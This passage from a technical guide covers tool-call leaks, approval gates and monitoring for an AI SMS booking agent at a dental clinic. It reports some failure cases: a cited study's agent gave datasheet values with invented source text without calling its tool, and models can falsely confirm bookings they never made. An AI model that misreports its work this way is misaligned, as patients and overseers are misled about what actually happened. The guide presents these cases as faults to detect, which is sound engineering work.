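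The notice also needs different wording, because a patient who follows its advice to ask again could move the appointment twice. The patient needs to know what the calendar currently shows.

### Confirming that the action happened

No filter can reliably determine whether "You're booked for Tuesday at 14:00" is true. The message has the right type and no odd characters, and the model could write it without calling the calendar. The conversation history isn't reliable evidence either. When a turn breaks off partway, OpenClaw leaves a short failure marker in the history, but according to its documentation, the marker doesn't show whether an earlier action was completed.

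The clinic can avoid judging the sentence by adding its own line to each reply. Before the reply goes out, code reads the patient's booking from the calendar and appends a line such as "Current booking: Tue 14:00." The model doesn't write this line and can't change it. If the calendar tool supports MCP's audience label, the tool can mark the line as meant for the user, and the software can pass it on unaltered.

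If the model wrongly reports that an appointment has moved, the patient receives a contradictory message, such as "You're booked for Tuesday at 14:00. Current booking: Mon 09:00." This is awkward, but the patient will probably ring the clinic. The current booking line also makes the missing-answer notice safe, because the patient can see whether the appointment has moved before asking again.

This works because a booking has a definite state that software can look up, which some actions lack. If the agent says it has passed on a complaint, for example, the best available evidence may be that the staff inbox accepted the message, and the agent should claim no more than that.

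### Approving messages to other people

A reply to a patient goes out without human approval because the patient asked a question and is waiting. A message to anyone else deserves more care. For example, a patient might ask the agent to send a treatment summary to an insurer. The summary contains medical details, the insurer didn't write first, and the clinic can't take the message back.

Two documented systems show how to pause for approval. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* guide describes a framework that stops when a tool call needs approval, returns the request to the developer's program and later continues from the saved state. The pause also covers tools used by an agent that works for another agent, so a helper agent can't send the summary unseen. In AG-UI's draft rules, the agent ends its run with a list of open questions. Once somebody has answered or explicitly abandoned every question,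 a new run continues with the answers. Nobody can approve an expired request, so a receptionist can't release last week's summary by accident.

AG-UI also forbids an agent from reporting a run as successful if the agent stopped to ask for approval. So the clinic's agent should tell the patient "I've asked the staff to check the summary," not "I've sent it."

An approver can catch only the problems they can see. When Claude Code forwards an approval request to a phone, it includes at most the first 200 characters of the tool's arguments. That would cover most of an ordinary text message, but not a diagnosis leaked in the third paragraph of a letter. The receptionist should see the full text and the recipient's name, and the software should require new approval if either changes. The software should also check who gave the approval. Anthropic tells developers to verify the individual sender,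 not just the group chat, because otherwise anyone in the group could approve a request.

The alert about swelling that affects a patient's breathing shouldn't wait for a receptionist. The clinic can approve that kind of message in advance, with fixed wording and a fixed recipient, so that the agent supplies only the booking number. In any case, the patient should get an emergency number at once.

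### The pipeline in pseudocode

The rules for a patient's message fit into a short program.

```
handle(request):
    recipient = request.sender           # set before the model runs
    done = {}                            # actions that changed something
    retries = 2

    repeat:
        items = parse(run_model())       # sort once, then use the types
        log(items)

        if items.tool_calls:
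            for call in items.tool_calls:
                if call in done:
                    result = done[call]  # never repeat a change
                else:
                    result = execute(call)   # checks arguments and approval
                    if result.may_have_changed_something:
                        done[call] = result
                tell_model(result)
            continue

        text = items.messages            # no other type reaches the patient
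        if text and items.complete and passes_last_check(text):
            send(recipient, text + booking_line(recipient))
            return

        if retries == 0: break
        retries = retries - 1
        tell_model(reason_for_hold)

    send(recipient, NOTICE + booking_line(recipient))
    alert_staff(request)
```

The agent framework also needs its usual limit on tool calls, or a model that kept checking the calendar would never finish. Here is how the program treats six outputs. The normal reply comes after the calendar has moved the appointment.

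| The model's output | What the program does | What the patient receives |
|---|---|---|
| Normal reply: "You're booked for Tuesday at 14:00." | It finds a complete message with nothing suspicious and sends it | The reply and the current booking |
| Proper call to move_appointment | It executes the call and returns the result to the model | Nothing yet, then a confirmation |
| The same call written as text | It holds the text because of the underscore and braces, then asks the model again | A confirmation after a short delay, if the model makes a proper call |
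| A sample call quoted in an explanation | It holds the text and asks again | An explanation in plain words, after a short delay |
| Labelled reasoning and no message | It logs the reasoning and asks for an answer | The answer, without the reasoning |
| Empty final reply | It asks again, up to twice | An answer, or the notice and the current booking |

If the server has no parser for the model's calls, retries of a call written as text will fail too. Every patient who asks for a new appointment will then get the notice. This will disrupt the clinic, but the staff will get an alert each time, so they will soon learn of the fault.

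The reasoning row depends on the parser labeling reasoning correctly. If the parser labels it as a message, it passes every test in the program and reaches the patient. The delivery code can't correct for a missing label, but the clinic can turn reasoning off or use a server that parses it reliably.

All of this protects only the messages that pass through the program. OpenClaw's web chat once displayed NO_REPLY because it bypassed the shared filter. AG-UI's draft requires the same checks even when an app reconnects or replays old events, and describes a route that skips them as "a hole in the guarantee, not an optimisation." The clinic can prevent such routes by giving only the send function the SMS service's password, so that no other code can text a patient.

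### Delay, false alarms and lost messages

The last check adds a delay that developers of voice agents will object to, because it needs text that the model has finished. An SMS goes out whole anyway, so the clinic's patients wait longer only when the software holds a reply. On a phone call, the software can check one sentence at a time. The caller waits for the first sentence, and the model can usually write the next one while the first is playing. But if a command appears in the third sentence, the software can no longer hold back the first two, which may already have promised a transfer.

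False alarms will probably outnumber real leaks. If 0.5% of replies contain a stray command, and the check catches all of them but also holds 1% of good replies, then in 1,000 replies it would hold 5 commands and about 10 good messages. Two thirds of the holds would be mistakes. Most of those mistakes would only require one more request to the model and delay the patient's reply by a few seconds. If the retry fixed nine out of ten, one good reply in a thousand would end in the notice. All of these rates are assumptions, but they show why holding is better than deleting, which would damage all ten good messages.

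Some false alarms will recur after a retry. For example, if a patient asks which email address the clinic has on file and the address contains an underscore, the model can't answer without using the underscore. Code could insert the address after the check, as it does with the booking line, or a member of staff could reply.

The most serious objection to the design is that it can lose messages, because every rule adds another way for a message to be held back. When a reply owed to a patient is lost, the owed-reply rule triggers a notice and an alert to the staff. Messages that nobody is waiting for lack that protection. When a timed check or scheduled job fails, OpenClaw records the failure but posts no missing-answer notice. If the clinic's agent noticed overnight that a dentist had called in sick, and the last check held its warning, no patient or colleague would know to ask for it. The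 clinic should put such held warnings in a list that somebody reads each morning before the first appointment.

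## How can a team find leaks before and after release?

In the quickest test, the clinic's developer sends the server one request without using an agent. The request includes one tool and a question that should trigger it, and the developer checks where the call arrives. Wilson calls this a one-minute diagnosis. It has three possible results.

| What the response contains | What it probably means | What to do next |
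|---|---|---|
| A call in the structured call field | The server can parse this model's calls | Test harder cases |
| A complete call in the text | The model chose correctly, but the server didn't parse the call | Change the parser or the provider |
| An ordinary answer and no call | The model declined, never saw the tool, or wrote a call that the server lost | Inspect the raw output |

The test leaves out the clinic's prompt, agent framework, delivery layer and SMS service, so none of them can be the cause if the tool call appears in the text.

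The third result is harder to interpret. Wang and Sang point out that a server can lose a call and still return a success code with an empty list of calls, the same response it gives when the model makes no call. They therefore also sent requests that forced a tool call. If a forced call arrives properly, the server can return structured calls, but automatic tool choice may still fail because it can depend on a different parser.

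A developer can check the raw output to see what the model generated. On Dynamo, adding `logprobs` to a request that isn't streamed makes the response include every generated token. NVIDIA warns that for some reasoning models this covers only the answer, so a call in the reasoning may still not show up.

### When to repeat the test

Wilson recommends repeating the test after any upgrade of the model or server, because a mismatched parser causes no error message. Wang and Sang's results show that changing the model can cause such a mismatch. They used the same server settings and the same 100 programming tasks for each model. The server recognised calls from the largest Qwen2.5-Instruct model in 88 tasks. It recognised none from the Qwen2.5-Coder model of the same size, although about 80 of that model's replies seemed to contain a call.

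A developer who uses a routing service needs to test more than one server. OpenRouter's manual page *Auto Exacto* explains that the company reorders providers on every request that includes tools, so the clinic's test may pass on one provider while a different one answers the next patient. OpenRouter fixes the provider for each run of its own benchmarks, and the clinic should do the same in its tests.

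The developer should then repeat the request with all of the agent's usual settings. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) describes an agent that was supposed to read values from technical datasheets. One setting forced its answers into a fixed format, and on the server for a Qwen model this also blocked the token that starts a tool call. The model never opened a datasheet, but it gave the right values with invented source text, and the benchmark counted this as a success. A test should therefore count the tool calls that ran as well as grade the answers.

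### Streaming and split markers

Wu Long, whose post describes the lines that went missing from OpenClaw's stream, advises developers to compare streamed and unstreamed output character by character. It is better to save one raw output and run it through both routes than to make two separate requests, because a model may write two different replies, even at the setting meant to make it least random.

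Streaming can also split a marker between any two characters. NO_REPLY has eight characters and seven places to split, so there are 2⁷ = 128 ways to divide it, including leaving it whole. A computer can quickly try them all. A 100-character reply can be divided in 2⁹⁹ ways, so developers have to test a sample.

llama.cpp's *test-chat.cpp*, from a program that runs open-weight models, gives the parser the first byte of a saved reply, then the first two, and so on to the end. It takes care not to split characters that need several bytes, such as emoji. At each step, the test adds up everything the parser would have streamed so far and compares the total with a fresh reading of the same text.

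This method never delivers a large piece that contains the end of one marker and the start of another. *Lab 16-01 — Tool-Call Parsing*, an exercise from an online course on vLLM, covers such cases by splitting the same text at random 50 times. Every split has to produce the same message and tool calls as the unsplit text. The exercise also checks that the parser releases text it held back as a possible marker, such as `<to` when `day>` follows.

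NVIDIA still lists one such fault as unresolved in Dynamo. If the text is split just after the first angle bracket of a closing reasoning tag, a tool call can be left in the reasoning. A tool call to move a patient's appointment would then have no effect, and the patient would see nothing odd.

### Long conversations and several calls

Tests that send only a single message can miss faults that depend on earlier messages in a conversation. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a developer's attempt to run Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 model on vLLM. In one test, the vLLM server produced 218 valid tool calls, while Moonshot's own service produced about 1,300. Two of the three causes of the shortfall involved earlier messages.

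In one, vLLM changed the format of an empty message that accompanied an earlier tool call, which put stray code into the model's prompt. In the other, an earlier call had an identifier in the wrong format. The model copied that format in a new call, and vLLM's parser failed on the identifier and discarded the whole call. After repairs, the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000. Many of the remaining errors were calls to tools that the current request didn't offer, such as an image generator mentioned earlier in the chat.

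The clinic should therefore replay long conversations that contain earlier tool calls, including some from another model. It should also plant a leaked command in one of these conversations to see whether the model repeats it.

Requests for several actions need their own test, since a parser may keep only the first call. In NVIDIA's *Tool Calling Probe Snapshot for Dynamo 1.2* (2026), gpt-oss-120b produced only one structured call when prompted for several, which NVIDIA attributes mostly to the model. In a different probe, Gemma 4 was prompted for an argument containing text that resembled a marker, and the argument arrived cut short. Both results would have passed a test that checked only for a structured call.

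The clinic also has to test each messaging service separately, because OpenClaw's web chat displayed NO_REPLY when Telegram and Discord didn't. The easiest way is to replace the model with a program that returns fixed outputs, such as a normal reply, a stray command and an empty message. The developer sends each output to a test phone through every service the clinic uses and reads what arrives.

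Every fault found this way should get a permanent test. Browning (2026), in *[Misc] Add 20 regression tests for 11 tool parser bug fixes*, reviewed about six months of repairs to vLLM's parsers and found that several of the repairs had no test to catch the bug if it returned.

### Comparing providers of the same model

In August 2025, Willison called for a shared set of tests that providers of open-weight models, or their customers, could run. Moonshot AI published one for its own models. According to its *K2 Vendor Verifier*, the company sends 4,000 requests to each provider and compares the responses with those from its own service.

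The test has two measures. Schema accuracy is the share of structured calls whose arguments fit the tool's definition. Trigger similarity measures whether the provider's model calls tools on the same requests as Moonshot's:

trigger similarity = 2a / (2a + b + c)

Here a is the number of requests on which both the provider and Moonshot made a tool call, b is the number on which only the provider did, and c is the number on which only Moonshot did. These are some of the results for the model K2 0905 on 15 November 2025.

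| Provider | Trigger similarity | Calls with valid arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Baseline | 1,274 of 1,274 (100%) |
| DeepInfra | At least 80% | 1,365 of 1,365 (100%) |
| Together | At least 80% | 911 of 1,266 (72%) |
| Groq | 69.5% | 1,042 of 1,042 (100%) |
| Nebius | 50.6% | 544 of 644 (84%) |

Moonshot accepts anything above 80%, because its own service averaged only 84% when tested repeatedly.

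Groq's perfect schema accuracy doesn't rule out leaks. The server doesn't report a call left in the text as a tool call, so the calculation excludes it. A leaked call would lower trigger similarity, but so would an ordinary answer in words without a tool call. A developer has to read the replies in group c to find leaks.

Moonshot AI has since expanded the test. *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, published with Kimi K2.6, describes six checks, including tool calls, image reading, long answers and programming. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Moonshot promises a public ranking of providers, but the announcement gives scores only for Moonshot's own service. A customer can run a smaller test with EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, which sends 2,000 of the original requests to any server.

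MiniMax, another Chinese developer of open-weight models, publishes a similar comparison. In February 2026, six routes to its M2.5 model through OpenRouter all had trigger similarity of about 99% and valid arguments in 96–99% of calls. A month earlier, one provider of the previous model had scored 81% and 85% on these measures. MiniMax also counts replies that contain reasoning but no answer or tool call, and treats even one as a sign of a faulty server. This count is a useful check for lost messages. MiniMax's figures for June cover only its own service.

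Oliva (2026) reports newer evidence from live traffic in *Auto Exacto*, a March post on OpenRouter's blog. Error rates for the models GLM-5 and GLM-4.7 fell from about 8% to about 1% when OpenRouter began to favour more reliable providers. Oliva attributes the errors to parsers more often than to compressed models, and says that providers differ most just after a model's launch. A team that adopts a new model in its first week should therefore test it more often.

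But OpenRouter's error rate covers only faults in structured calls, such as invalid JSON or an unknown tool name, so it doesn't count leaks either. The company's software records unparsed calls in the text but doesn't count them as invalid calls.

### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose that the clinic makes n test calls and sees no leaks. If each call leaks with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

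(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

| Clean calls | Upper bound on the leak rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 46 | 6.3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 60,000 | 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000 |

The first two rows use the exact formula because 3/n is slightly too high for small samples. In NVIDIA's June probes, DeepSeek V4 Pro had no failures in 46 requests. Even if those requests had been a random sample of real traffic, the failure rate could still have been about 6%.

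The last row shows the leak rate the clinic would need to keep its two-day risk below 1%. At 100 calls a day, supporting that figure would take 600 days of traffic without a leak, so the clinic would need automated tests. A single leak raises the bound to about 4.7/n, or 0.16% for 3,000 calls.

The bound applies only to the tested conditions, so a team that changes the model, parser or prompt has to start the count again from zero. Repeating one easy request 3,000 times shows very little about how the system handles patients who ask for two things at once. If leaks cluster in a few conversations, 3,000 calls from 300 conversations may give little more information than 300 independent trials, which would put the bound near 1%.

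### Monitoring live messages

The final check before sending produces the most useful record. Once somebody has removed the false alarms, the messages that the check held back show how often the agent tries to send a command. The clinic should count these messages by model version and messaging service, including those that a retry fixed. Otherwise retries could hide a parser that gets worse with each update.

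A member of staff has to read a random sample of delivered messages to find leaks the check missed, because the log can't show them. If a sample of 300 contains no leaks, the 3/n rule puts the rate of missed leaks below about 1%.

A programming assistant needs a narrower check than the clinic's, to avoid constant false alarms when its users discuss code. OpenRouter's rule flags text that starts with the name of a tool in the request, provided that either more call syntax follows the name or the name stands alone and has at least 12 characters. A tool mentioned later in ordinary prose does not trigger the rule.

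That avoids most false alarms but would miss some known leaks, such as "functions.transfer_call", which doesn't begin with the tool's name, and "end_call", which is too short on its own. A team running a programming assistant could use OpenRouter's rule for alerts and have someone review a sample of the other replies.

A team should also search for replies that promise an action without a matching call. When a reply says that an appointment has moved, software can look for a successful call to move_appointment with the same booking number and time. People need to review the flagged replies, since none of the 152 suspicious calls that Retell examined was a silent failure. The team can find lost messages by searching for appointments that moved without a confirmation.

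A sudden drop in tool calls is also a warning. If the clinic's agent normally averages ten calls an hour at random times, the chance of an hour with no calls is e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. An alert for such an hour would catch a broken parser the same morning, with almost no false alarms.

### What to do after a leak

The patient's appointment comes before the software.

1. **Check whether the action ran.** Staff should look in the calendar, because the conversation may contain a false confirmation.
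2. **Complete it or tell the patient.** If the Tuesday slot is still free and the patient clearly asked for it, staff can book it and confirm. If not, the clinic should send a correction, such as "Please ignore our last message. Your appointment is still Monday at 09:00." It should phone if the appointment is soon.
3. **Deal with any exposed data.** The clinic should replace a leaked password at once. If another patient's details went out, it should tell that patient.
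4. **Clean the conversation.** Before the agent replies again, software should remove the stray command and any exposed data from the history that the model receives, and put a plain statement of the calendar's current state in their place.
5. **Look for other cases.** The same fault may have affected every patient since the last successful test.

The best evidence for cleaning the conversation history comes from Kimi K2. Moonshot's service rewrites the identifiers of earlier tool calls into the correct format before passing them to the model, and Moonshot advises other providers to do the same. Nobody in these sources measured whether removing a leaked command prevents the next one, but removing it takes little work and also keeps the model from repeating private details.

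The clinic should keep the original in a log that few people can open, because whoever repairs the fault will need it. NVIDIA asks for the full request and response, the software versions and the command that started the server, including its parser setting. The clinic should reproduce the leak with an invented patient before sending any of this to a supplier.
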